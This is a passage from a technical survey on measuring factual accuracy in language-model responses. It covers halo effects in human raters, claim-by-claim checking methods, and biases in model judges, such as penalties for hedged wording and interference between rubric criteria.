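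Other projects scored several qualities separately but left out accuracy. Stanford CRFM's *HELM Instruct* (2024) scored responses on helpfulness, understandability, completeness, conciseness and harmlessness, because a single vote for the better response hides differences between these qualities. Gienapp, Hagen and colleagues (2025), in *The Viability of Crowdsourcing for RAG Evaluation*, collected 47,320 human judgments of responses based on retrieved documents. They cited Hosking and colleagues as a reason to score qualities separately, and asked raters about six qualities and overall quality. They omitted factual correctness because it would require raters to compare each response closely with its sources.

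That decision was sensible given the time available. A questionnaire with 15 pairs took 25 minutes on average, or 100 seconds per pair. In that time, a worker read two responses of roughly 270 words each and answered seven questions. An accuracy question answered at that pace would mostly have measured whether the responses sounded right.

*ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) argues that this is a general problem with rating scales for factual correctness. Because of a halo effect, raters mistake fluent, easily understood text for true text, even when they rate truthfulness on a separate scale. The paper recommends splitting the text into atomic facts before raters judge it.

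## Checking a response sentence by sentence and claim by claim

A careful rater who is asked whether a response contains a factual error has to check every statement, because a single false one makes the answer yes. A rater who instead answers from a general sense of how accurate the response seemed is making a holistic judgment, though only about accuracy. Zhang, Feng and Zhou (2026), in *Averaging Bias*, found signs that people often judge summaries this way.

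### One bad sentence among good ones

Summarisation benchmarks usually count a summary as unfaithful if the source fails to support even one of its sentences. An unsupported sentence is an inconsistency error even if it is true. But most benchmarks record only one human label per summary, so readers can't tell how annotators reached it.

Zhang and colleagues give the example of a three-sentence summary with one unsupported sentence. If supported sentences score 1 and unsupported ones 0, the strict rule takes the minimum, 0, and the summary fails. An annotator who asks whether the summary is mostly right is closer to taking the mean, (1 + 1 + 0)/3 = 0.67, and may well pass it. Averaging also favours long texts, because one unsupported sentence would still leave a ten-sentence summary with a mean of 0.9.

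To find out which rule people follow, the researchers had five open-weight language models label every sentence in four benchmarks. They compared the minimum and the mean of each summary's sentence labels with the human label. If the models made no mistakes and the annotators applied the strict rule, the minimum would match the human labels perfectly and the mean would match them less well. The table gives the correlations for Qwen3-32B, the most accurate of the five models.

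| Benchmark | Minimum and human label | Mean and human label | Suspicious summaries | Rejected sentences confirmed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AggreFact-CNN | 0.39 | 0.41 | 2% | 10 of 13 |
| AggreFact-Other | 0.19 | 0.24 | 40% | 22 of 28 |
| DiverSumm | 0.40 | 0.41 | 7% | 5 of 10 |
| HaluEval | 0.39 | 0.47 | 14% | 24 of 27 |

The mean matched the human labels better for all five models on AggreFact-Other and HaluEval, but for only three on the other two benchmarks. A summary counted as suspicious if its human label was "faithful" but all five models rejected at least one of its sentences. The researchers reviewed up to 25 suspicious summaries per benchmark and agreed with the models about 61 of the 78 rejected sentences. They couldn't see the models' answers, but they labeled only the rejected sentences, so they could guess what the models had decided.

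Mistakes by the models could also make the mean look better than the minimum. One wrongly rejected sentence changes the minimum from 1 to 0, but it changes the mean of a ten-sentence summary only from 1 to 0.9. Zhang and colleagues therefore calculated how high a model's error rate would have to be for such mistakes to explain the result, and they report that all five models stayed below that limit. I find this unconvincing for AggreFact-Other, where the limit was 32% and the weakest model was wrong about 29% of just 28 usable sentences. An ordinary 95% interval for that error rate runs from about 15% to 47%. The calculation also assumes that errors on different sentences are independent. Nearly all the summaries that the researchers labelled by hand from this benchmark were either entirely faithful or entirely unfaithful.

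HaluEval is also weak evidence about annotators, because its labels mostly reflect where a summary came from. The faithful summaries came from an existing news dataset, and a language model wrote the unfaithful ones.

A follow-up used two datasets in which people had labelled about 10,000 individual sentences. A model split each sentence into roughly five atomic claims, and five judge models checked each claim against the source. Taking the mean across a sentence's claims matched the human labels better than taking the minimum in all ten comparisons, by 0.03 to 0.16. One sentence that people had accepted cited Resolution 20-0386, but the number in the source was 21-0386. However, when the researchers reviewed 20 accepted sentences in which all five judge models had rejected a claim, they confirmed an error in only nine. People evidently do let small errors pass in otherwise sound text, but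 how often is uncertain. Nobody varied the tone in any of this work, so it doesn't show that a confident tone makes people let errors pass.

*Beyond Majority Vote* (2026) avoids the problem of unreliable model labels because people judged both the whole response and its sections. They rated the accuracy of medical answers from 1 to 3 and marked which sections contained an error. The correlation between the accuracy rating and the share of sections with errors was only −0.39. Most answers with the top accuracy rating had at least one faulty section. Even answers with an error in every section were most often rated fully accurate. But the section labels had gone through an extra round of adjudication, so some of the difference may come from more careful work rather than from judging smaller units.

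Smaller units may also help raters agree. In *CQA-Eval* (2025), experts rated long answers to clinical questions. Their agreement on correctness was 0.74 with one coarse rating per answer and about 0.9 with finer-grained ratings, where 1 is perfect agreement. But their agreement on relevance fell from 0.71 to about 0.3, probably because a sentence's relevance depends on the rest of the answer. Smaller units are therefore better suited to judging factual errors than to judging some other criteria.

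### From a response to a list of verdicts

A sentence still carries its tone, and it can contain several claims. In 2023, Min and colleagues introduced FActScore, which splits a text into atomic claims and calculates the share that a knowledge source supports. SAFE, by Wei and colleagues (2024), added a step to rewrite each claim so that it makes sense alone, and searched Google for evidence. In *Factcheck-Bench*, Wang, Gangi Reddy and colleagues (2023) had people check claims in a similar way, in eight steps that end with correcting the response. Leaving out the corrections, the main steps are extracting the claims, restating them, finding evidence, judging each claim and combining the verdicts.

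Take another invented response about the Suez Canal:

> The Suez Canal opened in 1859, without doubt. It joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea, so it clearly spared ships from London to Bombay the voyage round Africa. Britain had opposed the project, but it bought Egypt's shares in the canal company in 1875, perhaps because British ships used the canal most.

Extracting and restating the claims might give this list:

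| Restated claim | Words left out | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The Suez Canal opened in 1859. | "without doubt" | False |
| The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea. | | True |
| The Suez Canal spared ships from London to Bombay the voyage round Africa. | "so", "clearly" | True |
| Britain opposed the building of the Suez Canal. | | True |
| Britain bought Egypt's shares in the Suez Canal Company in 1875. | "but" | True |
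| British ships used the Suez Canal more than other countries' ships did. | "perhaps because" | True |

To extract claims, Wang and colleagues split a response into sentences and then into claims with one fact or property each. They set aside opinions, questions and remarks such as "As a language model, I cannot". Deciding when a claim is small enough is hard. Metropolitansky and Larson (2025), in *Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims*, point out that a claim about a plastic bag ban in California could be divided until one of the claims is "California exists".

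Some claims have to be restated before anyone can check them. A checker has to replace "it" with "Canada" in "It does not have a king", and "the project" with "the building of the canal" in the Suez paragraph.

Wang and colleagues' system supplied five passages to check each claim against. Annotators could settle 439 of 661 claims from these, but had to search by hand for evidence on the rest. With software to help them, they took 15 to 30 minutes to annotate a response of 50 to 150 words. Without it, a 120-word response took about an hour and a half. Hosking and colleagues' raters did not have time for this kind of checking.

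The annotators marked whether each passage supported the claim, partly supported it, refuted it or was irrelevant. They then labelled the claim true, false or lacking enough evidence. The third label is useful because a rater who can only choose true or false has to guess when the evidence is insufficient, and a confident tone could influence that guess.

Five of the six Suez claims are true, so FActScore's method gives 5/6, or 0.83. Because this score is a mean, it can obscure the false date even when a developer has checked every claim. To determine whether the response contains any factual error, the developer should take the minimum of the claim scores, which is 0.

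The minimum, however, magnifies a checker's false alarms. Suppose a checker wrongly rejects 5% of true claims, independently of one another. It would fail 26% (1 − 0.95⁶) of responses that consist of six true claims, and 64% of those with 20. Checking the rejected claims a second time would help, and would take much less work than checking every claim twice.

### What restating removes

Restating the date on its own removes both "without doubt" and the five true statements that accompanied it, which could have persuaded a rater that the writer knew the subject. Someone who reads all six claims in order can more or less reconstruct the paragraph, so to get the full benefit, a developer should give the claims to different raters or mix them with claims from other responses.

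However, restated claims are not always neutral. Metropolitansky and Larson give the example "The iconic American flag has 50 stars and 13 stripes", from which a good method extracts the numbers of stars and stripes, but a bad one might extract only "The American flag is iconic". They compared methods on 396 answers by Microsoft Copilot. SAFE extracted at least one claim from more than 90% of the sentences that human annotators judged to contain nothing verifiable, compared with about 12% for Claimify, their own method. Claimify first uses a language model to delete the unverifiable parts of a sentence. This step could also remove boosters such as "clearly", although they did not test this.

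The model that extracts the claims can introduce errors. Metropolitansky and Larson found that the original text did not support 1% of Claimify's claims, 3% of SAFE's and 11% of those from a method called DnD. A rater who correctly rejects one of these claims would be reporting an error that is not in the response.

### What restating can damage

The last Suez sentence only suggests that Britain bought the shares because its ships used the canal most. The list in the table leaves this suggestion out, but another extractor might restate it as "Britain bought Egypt's shares because British ships used the canal most", which drops the hedge and makes a much stronger claim.

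A developer could record how certain a statement sounds before removing the hedge. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes a prompt that tells a language model to rate a statement's assertiveness from 0 to 1, paying special attention to hedges. The developer could store that rating next to the verdict to preserve the difference between "may have opened in 1859" and "opened in 1859, without doubt". The person checking the date would see neither wording.

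Removing a claim from its context can change the verdict on it. Metropolitansky and Larson imagine a podcast about electric vehicles on which John Smith supports government regulations. A checker who receives only "John Smith supports government regulations" might find that he opposes regulating healthcare and call the claim false. To measure how often this happens, the researchers had a language model add all the missing context to each claim, then searched for evidence and judged both versions. The verdicts differed for 11% to 14% of claims, depending on the extraction method and search engine. Some of these differences may come from the search or the judging model rather than the missing context.

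Adding all the context back creates large claims that fail if any detail is wrong. *TriQua* (Liu, Thoma and Rettinger, 2026) gives the example that France had a population of 64.5 million as of 2026, excluding overseas departments. It separates the core claim about the population from its two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion, and counts each of the three as one unit. If only the year is wrong, the statement scores 2/3 instead of 0. On 157 biographies written by ChatGPT, the method's scores correlated with human scores at about 0.9. Two older methods did almost as well, so the main advantage is probably that a reader can see which detail was wrong.

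An extractor can also miss claims, and checkers won't see a false statement that it leaves off the list. In Metropolitansky and Larson's comparison, Claimify's claims covered 88% of the verifiable details in the text, while claims from VeriScore, a stricter method, covered 56%.

Responses can also omit relevant facts. A response can score well on the share of its claims that are true by making few claims, as Liu and colleagues note. One containing only "The Suez Canal joins the Mediterranean to the Red Sea" would get a perfect score. This matters when comparing tones, because the cautious responses in Hosking and colleagues' experiment tended to contain fewer factual claims. SAFE addresses the problem by setting a target number of facts. *Beyond Precision* (2026) instead compiles a list of relevant facts from retrieved documents and measures how many of them the response covers.

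Claim-by-claim checking fails most seriously when every claim is true but the whole is misleading. Suppose a response said, "Britain bought Egypt's shares in the canal company in 1875. It opposed the project." Both claims would pass, but readers would wrongly conclude that Britain opposed the project after buying the shares.

Zheng, Lapata and Pan (2025), in *Long-Form Information Alignment Evaluation Beyond Atomic Facts*, tested evaluators on texts like this. They split summaries of books and television episodes into events, changed the order and had a language model write each new sequence as a smooth story. In one example, a man was violent before a woman left him and went out with someone else, but the altered version made it look as if her outing had provoked him. They then measured how often an evaluator scored the accurate text higher than the altered one, where guessing would achieve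 50%. FActScore's result was 50.5%. It splits the text into separate claims, which removes the order of events, the only thing wrong with the altered text. The same language model, GPT-4o-mini, reached 64.2% when it judged the whole text at once, which is better but still poor.

Splitting a response into claims often removes causes as well. *VeriFact* (2025) reports that language models tend to leave out relations between facts by dropping expressions such as "Afterward" and "due to". A developer can partly solve this by treating a relation as its own claim, such as "Britain opposed the canal before it bought the shares". A rater could then check the order of events without seeing the original wording. It would still be wise to have someone separately read the whole response for misleading implications.

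### What to show the person who checks a claim

A rater who sees a claim without evidence may have to guess. *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness* (Si, Goyal and colleagues, 2023) tested what kind of help works best. Each of 80 crowd workers received 20 claims, half of them true. Other people had written the claims from Wikipedia to be as deceptive as possible. One group saw only the claim. A second also saw ten paragraphs from Wikipedia, a third saw an explanation by ChatGPT of why the claim was true or false, and a fourth saw both. A fifth group saw two explanations, one arguing for the claim and one against it.

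Participants judged 59% of claims correctly without help, 73% with the paragraphs and 74% with the explanation. The explanation was also faster, at about one minute per claim compared with two and a half. But ChatGPT's verdict was wrong for 22% of the claims, and its explanations did a lot of harm there:

| Help | Accuracy when ChatGPT was right | Accuracy when ChatGPT was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| None | 61% | 49% |
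| Wikipedia paragraphs | 79% | 54% |
| Explanation | 87% | 35% |
| Paragraphs and explanation | 87% | 43% |
| Explanations for both sides | 73% | 56% |

When the explanation was wrong, people did worse than chance. Adding the Wikipedia paragraphs did not significantly help, even though participants spent as long as those who had only the paragraphs. Many said the explanation looked convincing, especially when it quoted the paragraphs, even if the quotations or reasoning were wrong. Si and colleagues did not vary the tone of the explanations, so it is unclear how much of this was due to confident wording. Still, a developer who removes persuasive wording from a claim may lose the benefit by showing raters a fluent argument for it.

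ChatGPT in 2023 was much less accurate than current models. If the percentages in the table stayed the same, explanations would give higher overall accuracy than paragraphs whenever the model was right more than about 70% of the time. If the model were right 95% of the time, people would get 84% of claims right with explanations and 78% with paragraphs. But with explanations, they would correct only about a third of the model's mistakes. Always accepting the model's verdict would achieve 95%, so the main reason to involve people is to catch those mistakes, and explanations make them worse at it.

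Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025), in *Human-AI Complementarity*, tested this division of labour at Google DeepMind. Crowd workers checked single sentences from responses by Gemini, Google's language model. An AI checker judged 87.7% of the sentences correctly, compared with 75.1% for individual workers. But on the 280 sentences where the checker's confidence was lowest, it was right only 60.5% of the time, while the workers' majority vote was right 71.3% of the time. The researchers therefore left these sentences to people and tried nine ways of helping them.

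Only search results with selected quotations significantly improved individual accuracy, from 69.3% to 73.3%. They helped when the checker's verdict was right and did no apparent harm when it was wrong. Adding the checker's reasoning and verdicts raised accuracy to as much as 86% when the verdict was right, but made people significantly less accurate than unaided workers when it was wrong.

The evidence that the quotations help is not very strong. With nine kinds of help tested, one result this strong (p = 0.023) could easily occur by chance. In a later round, when the workers had more practice and judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly without help, the quotations no longer improved their accuracy. Showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdicts and confidence now made them less accurate overall. The harm from showing people a model's conclusions is therefore better established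 than the benefit of showing them its sources.

People may judge a model's answers differently depending on whether they also see its arguments. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (2026), participants saw a model's two most likely answers to questions where its confidence was low. Their accuracy rose by 17 percentage points when the model's first choice was right and did not fall when it was wrong.

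### Tone and the size of the unit

No published experiment seems to have varied tone and compared people who judged whole responses with people who judged separate claims, though one may exist. Restating the claims plausibly protects raters from a confident tone because they no longer see the original wording, but this is an inference rather than a measured effect.

*Rethinking the Evaluation of LLM Fact-Checkers* (2026) comes fairly close to making part of this comparison. Annotators read the question, the full response and possible evidence before labelling each claim. Two other annotators then relabelled 50 of the claims, seeing only each claim and the passage the first annotators had relied on. All three sets of labels agreed on 94% of these claims, which suggests that seeing the full response makes little difference once a rater has a relevant passage. But the first annotators had chosen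 the passages, so if a confident response had made them stop searching too early, the other two would have seen the same inadequate evidence. The labelling cost about $7.50 per claim. At that price, checking a Factcheck-Bench response, which has about seven claims, would cost about $54.

A direct test would use confident and hedged versions of the same responses, with the same planted errors. One group of raters would judge whole responses, another would judge single sentences in their original wording, and a third would judge restated claims. All raters should have access to the same evidence. If tone affected the second group as much as the first, then judging smaller units would not be enough to reduce its effect, and any reduction in the third group would come from restating the claims.

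The third group might not be necessary. If the extraction works as intended, the confident and hedged versions produce identical lists of claims, so tone cannot influence the raters. Researchers could easily test this by extracting claims from both versions and comparing the lists. Any differences would most likely be in the hedged statements, which an extractor might skip as unverifiable or restate as if they were certain. If it skipped them, the hedged version would seem to contain fewer errors, and tone would have affected the count before the raters saw any claims.

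Comparing the first two groups would take a lot of data. Suppose raters of whole responses caught 70% of the errors in hedged text and 58% in confident text, while raters of single sentences caught 70% in both. To have an 80% chance of detecting this difference in the effect of tone at the 5% significance level, the researchers would need about 480 independent judgments of flawed text for each combination of tone and unit.

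## Language models as judges of single criteria

A model judge is not short of time, as Hosking and colleagues' crowd workers were, and it costs much less, so developers often use one instead of people. But replacing people removes the influence of style only if the model ignores style, and three separate problems can stop a model judge from treating a criterion on its own merits. The wording of a response can change the verdict even when the judge answers only one question. Other criteria in the same request can change the verdict. And a halo effect can make the scores on all the criteria too similar. Each problem needs a different test:

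| Problem | What the experimenter changes | What the experimenter keeps fixed |
|---|---|---|
| Wording changes a verdict | The tone of the response | Its content and the question |
| Criteria affect one another | The other criteria in the request | The response and the question |
| Scores are too similar | Nothing, but compares the scores with an estimate of quality | The response and the rubric |

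### Hedges and boosters in fixed answers

*Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?* (2024) introduced EMBER, a benchmark that tests whether hedges and boosters change a judge's verdicts. It uses 2,000 answers that GPT-4 and New Bing gave to factual questions, and that people had already labelled correct or incorrect. GPT-4o added a booster such as "very confidently" to one copy of each answer and a hedge such as "I'm not sure" to another, using the 20 boosters and 20 hedges that language models produce most often. Human annotators then checked that these additions hadn't changed the answers' correctness and edited any answers that sounded unnatural. Unlike Hosking and colleagues' hidden instructions, this method keeps the content fixed.

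Each judge received the question, one version of the answer and a reference answer, and labeled the answer correct or incorrect. The table gives the percentage of GPT-4's answers that each judge labeled incorrect. GPT-4 gave 844 correct answers and 156 incorrect ones.

| Judge | Correct, plain | Correct, booster | Correct, hedge | Incorrect, plain | Incorrect, booster | Incorrect, hedge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
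| Llama 3 8B | 5.0% | 9.9% | 52.2% | 46.8% | 61.6% | 87.2% |
| Llama 3 70B | 5.2% | 5.6% | 8.2% | 67.9% | 73.7% | 76.2% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 17.4% | 22.1% | 22.6% | 85.3% | 91.1% | 89.8% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 13.5% | 13.5% | 11.5% | 91.7% | 91.4% | 88.5% |
| GPT-4o | 7.3% | 8.8% | 26.3% | 82.1% | 83.3% | 88.6% |

Hedges made four of the five judges reject more answers, whether or not the answers were correct. By the formulas given earlier, hedges lowered GPT-4o's threshold for rejecting an answer from 0.27 to −0.29. They also lowered its sensitivity from about 2.4 to 1.8, meaning it became somewhat worse at telling correct answers from incorrect ones.

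These changes are too one-sided to be random variation. When GPT-4o judged hedged versions of the correct answers, it switched from accepting to rejecting 19.4% of them, and from rejecting to accepting only 0.4%. The effect was smaller for New Bing's correct answers, where hedges raised GPT-4o's rejection rate from 11.1% to 17.7%.

Both Llama models and GPT-4o reported fewer errors in confident answers than in hedged ones, as the crowd workers had. Compared with plain wording, however, confident wording barely changed GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts and made the other four judges reject slightly or considerably more answers. For these judges, the difference between confident and hedged text comes from a penalty for hedging. A developer who compared only confident and plain text could wrongly conclude that the judge was immune to confident wording, or even resistant to it.

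The researchers also asked the judges to choose between a correct and an incorrect response to the same instruction, using 823 pairs and showing each pair in both orders. GPT-4o chose correctly 93.3% of the time when both responses were plain. Its accuracy fell to 88.3% when only the correct response had a hedge and rose to 96.2% when only the incorrect one did. Llama 3 8B's accuracy fell from 77.0% to 46.8% when only the correct response had a hedge, so it chose the incorrect response slightly more often than the correct one. When the incorrect response also had a booster, Llama's accuracy was 52.2%, which again suggests that boosters did not make the judges favor a response.

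A judge's penalty for hedging can reverse a comparison between models. Llama 3 70B preferred GPT-4o's responses to GPT-3.5's 58.6% of the time. Adding hedges to GPT-4o's responses alone lowered that rate to 22.8%.

The human judges in EMBER did not treat hedged answers as worse. Three groups of three people judged 100 answers with the reference answer in view, and each group saw a different version. Their accuracy was 87.3% for plain answers, 87.3% for answers with boosters and 87.0% for hedged ones. A stricter examiner might treat some hedged answers as refusals, such as one that begins "I cannot provide a definitive answer, but" and then gives one.

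The human test was small and could easily have missed a difference of a few percentage points. Overall accuracy can also hide a change in threshold, because extra false alarms and extra hits partly cancel out. But hedges lowered GPT-4o's accuracy by about 10 points across all 2,000 answers, and a drop that large among people would probably have shown up. People with a reference answer were therefore less affected by hedging than GPT-4o was with the same reference.

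### Reference answers and text that imitates them

*Curse of Knowledge* tested whether a reference answer helps judges when a response is written to exploit that answer. The researchers had GPT-4o-mini rewrite the weaker response in each of 1,056 pairs, drawn from 12 kinds of task, to exploit the reference answer without changing the response's meaning. The table shows how often the judges chose the better response.

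| Judge | Original, no reference | Original, with reference | Rewritten, no reference | Rewritten, with reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 67.5% | 70.6% | 56.7% | 56.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 69.2% | 74.0% | 59.7% | 58.1% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 72.3% | 72.9% | 64.3% | 59.8% |
| o4-mini | 73.6% | 76.3% | 64.9% | 63.9% |

Reference answers improved accuracy on the original pairs but slightly reduced it on the rewritten ones. Most of the drop came from the rewriting itself, which lowered DeepSeek-V3's accuracy by about 10 points even without a reference answer. Some of the rewritten responses may have been better than the originals, which would justify a different judgment. Language models also wrote the reference answers in this part of the study, so some of those may have been wrong.

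A second experiment in the same paper is closer to a test of whether style can hide an error. The judges had to find the mistake in a flawed solution to an Olympiad mathematics problem, with the official solution as a reference. DeepSeek-R1 then rewrote the flawed solutions in the style of the official ones, with formulaic expressions such as "therefore" and "let x be". The researchers counted how often a judge that had originally found the mistake then missed it. GPT-4o-mini missed it in 55% of cases, compared with 8% for unaltered solutions. For the other four judges, the rate was 27% to 40%, compared with 8% to 27% for unaltered solutions.

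After the rewriting, every judge was worse at finding mistakes it had found before, even with a correct solution to compare against. However, mathematical phrasing differs from assertiveness, and the rewriting could have changed some of the mathematics. A judge can use a reference as evidence about the content, but it can also reward a response for resembling the reference. Giving the judge a list of the facts in the official solution instead of the full text might reduce that second effect, though *Curse of Knowledge* did not test this.

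None of these experiments compared judges with and without a search tool. Search could help with claims that no reference answer covers, but it may not remove the influence of tone, since tone influenced EMBER's judges even though they were given the correct answer.

### Emotion, authority and newer judges

GPT-4o and the other judges in EMBER date from 2024 or earlier. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff, 2026) tested seven language models as judges, five of them from 2026, including GPT-6.1 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5.5. It also tested eight decision models, which return a probability for each permitted answer and write no text.

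The judges chose the better of two responses. To test the influence of emotion, the researchers used 150 pairs in which both responses reached the right answer but one explained it more clearly. They used versions in which one response sounded cheerful, sad, angry or fearful. In other tests, they added a fake citation to a response or told the judge that between 60% and 90% of people preferred one response.

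A judge may change its verdict even when it receives exactly the same request twice. Lukassen and colleagues therefore subtract this inconsistency:

E = C − R

where C is the share of verdicts that stay the same when the researchers resend the original request, and R is the share that stay the same when they add the emotional tone or other cue. If a judge repeats 97% of its verdicts on the original requests but keeps only 85% after a change of tone, E is 12 percentage points. The researchers call a judge biased in a test only if the whole 95% interval for E lies above 5 points.

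By this standard, every decision model was biased in at least three of the twelve tests, and one or more were biased in eight. Emotional tone affected them most. When the better response had an emotional tone, the accuracy of a typical decision model fell from 99% to 42%, so it chose the worse response more often than not. The 2026 language models were less biased than the decision models and hardly changed their verdicts when the order of the two responses was reversed. But the same requests tended to mislead both kinds of judge.

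These tests asked for an overall preference based on six criteria, including helpfulness and accuracy, so a judge could reasonably mark down an angry explanation as less helpful. The tests therefore do not show that emotion changes a verdict on factual accuracy alone. None of them used hedges or boosters. Nobody seems to have published an equivalent of EMBER for 2026 judges, though one may exist.

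Larger and more accurate judges tend to be less sensitive to irrelevant features. Yang, Hou and Yang (2026), in *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, compared eight judges on 419 response pairs designed to mislead them. The smallest, Qwen3-1.7B, changed 32% of its verdicts when the responses swapped places, compared with 12% to 15% for the MiniMax models. Adding harmless padding affected 55% of the smallest judge's verdicts and about 13% of the MiniMax models'. Across the eight judges, accuracy correlated at −0.96 with sensitivity to response order.

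However, a judge that is robust to the order of answers may not be robust to their tone. EMBER also found that larger judges were generally more robust, but GPT-4o penalised hedges in factual answers much more than GPT-4 Turbo did. Developers should therefore test a new judge on hedged and confident versions of the same answers, even if it does well on other tests of bias.

### Verdicts that depend on the other criteria

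A developer can send a judge a rubric of ten criteria in one request or in ten. One request is cheaper, but the verdict on each criterion may then depend on the others. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) calls this rubric interference. If v(r | R) is the verdict on criterion r when the judge receives the set of criteria R, an ideal judge would satisfy

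v(r | R) = v(r | R′)

for any two sets R and R′ that both contain r.

To test this, the researchers kept the response fixed and compared the verdict on each criterion when judged alone with the verdict when judged in a full set. They also varied the set's size and order and added criteria from unrelated conversations. The judges were three Qwen3 models and Llama 3.1 8B. The table gives the results for the largest, Qwen3-32B.

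| Benchmark | Scale | Average number of criteria | Same verdict alone and together | Responses with every verdict the same |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical conversations) | Yes or no | 11.5 | 88.7% | 36% |
| ResearchQA (scientific questions) | 0–4 | 7.5 | 72.0% | 25% |
| FLASK (general instructions) | 1–5 | 3 | 70.1% | 41% |

The researchers used at most ten criteria per response, so the HealthBench average was lower in the tests. Random variation explains little of the disagreement, because repeated requests with different random seeds gave the same verdicts at least 98% of the time.

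A small rate of disagreement on each criterion affects many responses, because a single changed verdict changes a response's set of scores. On FLASK, if each of three verdicts had an independent 70.1% chance of staying the same, all three would stay the same for 34% of responses. The actual figure was 41%, so the changes were somewhat concentrated in certain responses but still widespread.

Interference increased with the number of criteria. On ResearchQA's scale, Qwen3-32B's scores changed by an average of 0.20 points with two criteria and 0.36 with eight. Criteria from unrelated conversations also had an effect. When the researchers added them, Qwen3-32B kept all its verdicts for only 20% of responses.

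In one example from FLASK, Qwen3-14B judged a response that gave a plausible but imprecise term without a citation. The model gave it 3 out of 5 for both comprehension and factuality when judging each criterion alone, but 4 for comprehension and 2 for factuality when judging them together. The scores moved apart, so this cannot be a halo effect. The factuality criterion was whether reliable evidence or a citation supported the response, not whether the response was true.

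A likely cause is that the judge has already written its analysis of the first criterion when it starts on the second. In ten examples, the researchers measured attention, roughly how much the model draws on each earlier part of the text. While Qwen3-14B wrote about the second criterion, 17% of its attention went to its analysis of the first.

They then trained the judges to reduce interference. In each training step, the judge analysed all the criteria together, and a slowly updated copy of it processed each part of that analysis given only the relevant criterion. The training moved the judge's word-by-word probabilities towards the copy's. On ResearchQA, the share of responses for which Qwen3-8B gave the same verdicts whether it judged the criteria separately or together rose from 22% to 59%. Qwen3-32B did not improve on HealthBench.

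More consistent verdicts are not necessarily more accurate. The researchers compared the original judges' HealthBench verdicts with those of GPT-4.1. For the two larger Qwen3 models, separate verdicts agreed with GPT-4.1 slightly more often than joint ones (83.0% against 81.5% for Qwen3-32B). For the two smallest judges, joint verdicts agreed more often (77.3% against 72.9% for Qwen3-8B). The researchers acknowledge that related criteria may sometimes provide useful context. GPT-4.1 can also be wrong, so these figures do not establish which method is more accurate.

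This work did not vary the style of the responses, but interference between criteria means style can indirectly affect a factuality verdict. If the rubric also includes clarity or professionalism, the judge may write a favourable analysis of a confident response and then draw on it when judging the facts.

### Similar scores on every criterion

*Curse of Knowledge* uses the term "criteria entanglement" for a halo effect in model judges. To test for it, the researchers had a model alter responses to exploit this effect. They then compared how often the judge's score rose by a set amount with the rate for unaltered responses.

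| Judge | Creative writing, unaltered | Creative writing, altered | Role-play, unaltered | Role-play, altered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 4% | 19% | 15% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 15% | 29% | 15% | 17% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7% | 22% | 4% | 15% |
| QwQ-32B | 19% | 38% | 15% | 28% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 8% | 34% | 13% | 21% |

The alterations raised the rate by 14 to 26 percentage points for creative writing and changed it by −6 to +13 points for role-play. The researchers attribute the smaller effect in role-play to the judges scoring each criterion independently. That may be right, but the two tasks also used different texts, rubrics and scoring methods. The role-play judges deducted points for specific faults, which makes a general impression less able to affect the score. A proper comparison would apply both scoring methods to the same texts.

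*LLM Judges as Raters* made such a comparison as part of an audit of essay scoring. Its author, Sunkavalli, preregistered his hypotheses and measured the halo effect using the part of each score not explained by essay quality, criterion difficulty or judge harshness. A judge shows a halo effect if these unexplained parts tend to be high or low together across an essay's criteria.

In the registered comparison, the average correlation between these remaining scores was 0.26 for the 12 model judges and 0.15 for trained human raters. But the judges scored Portuguese essays on five criteria, while the humans scored English essays on different ones. Even the two groups of human raters differed greatly, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.07 for one set of English essays and 0.26 for another.

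Sunkavalli therefore had the model judges score the same English essays on the same criteria as the human raters. The result reversed:

| Essays | Model judges, median | Model judges, range | Two human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.19 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.37 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No model judge showed more halo than the more affected of the two human raters. The audit found no credible evidence that model judges show more halo than trained humans, but it did not conclude that they show less. The check was exploratory, and Sunkavalli commissioned it only after seeing the registered result. He considers the question unresolved.

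Analysing the human raters together with the model judges may also have exaggerated the humans' halo relative to the models'. The humans' correlations were between 0.00 and 0.26 when he analysed them alone, but between 0.36 and 0.59 in the joint analysis. The models far outnumbered the two humans, so the joint estimate of an essay's quality probably reflected mostly the models' scores. If a human rater thought an essay was better than those scores implied, all of that rater's scores for that essay would be higher than predicted, which would look like halo.

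None of these measurements varied tone, and a judge with no halo at all could still penalise hedges on the factuality criterion alone.

### One criterion per request

*Autorubric* sends each criterion to the judge in a separate request, to reduce halo effects and keep the judge from confusing one criterion with another. With three judges and ten criteria, grading one response takes 30 requests. Each judge gives a verdict with a short explanation. It can also answer that it cannot assess the criterion, so it doesn't have to guess when it has too little information.

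Separate requests prevent rubric interference because the judge sees no other criteria or earlier analysis. They also reduce halo. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, six cheaper judges scored the same Portuguese essays with joint and separate requests. Separate requests cut the median correlation from 0.31 to 0.16, and the correlation fell for five of the six judges. Wu and Aji had also found that GPT-4 judged accuracy better when asked about accuracy alone.

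Some halo can survive separate requests, as can the influence of tone, because the judge reads the same response each time and may form the same impression of it. EMBER's judges assessed only whether an answer was correct, and hedges still made GPT-4o reject many more correct answers, so the effect could not have come from judging another criterion in the same request. Separate requests therefore keep style from affecting a factuality verdict through judgments of other criteria, but style can still affect the verdict directly. To prevent that, a developer has to change what the judge reads, for example by extracting the claims and restating them without the original tone.

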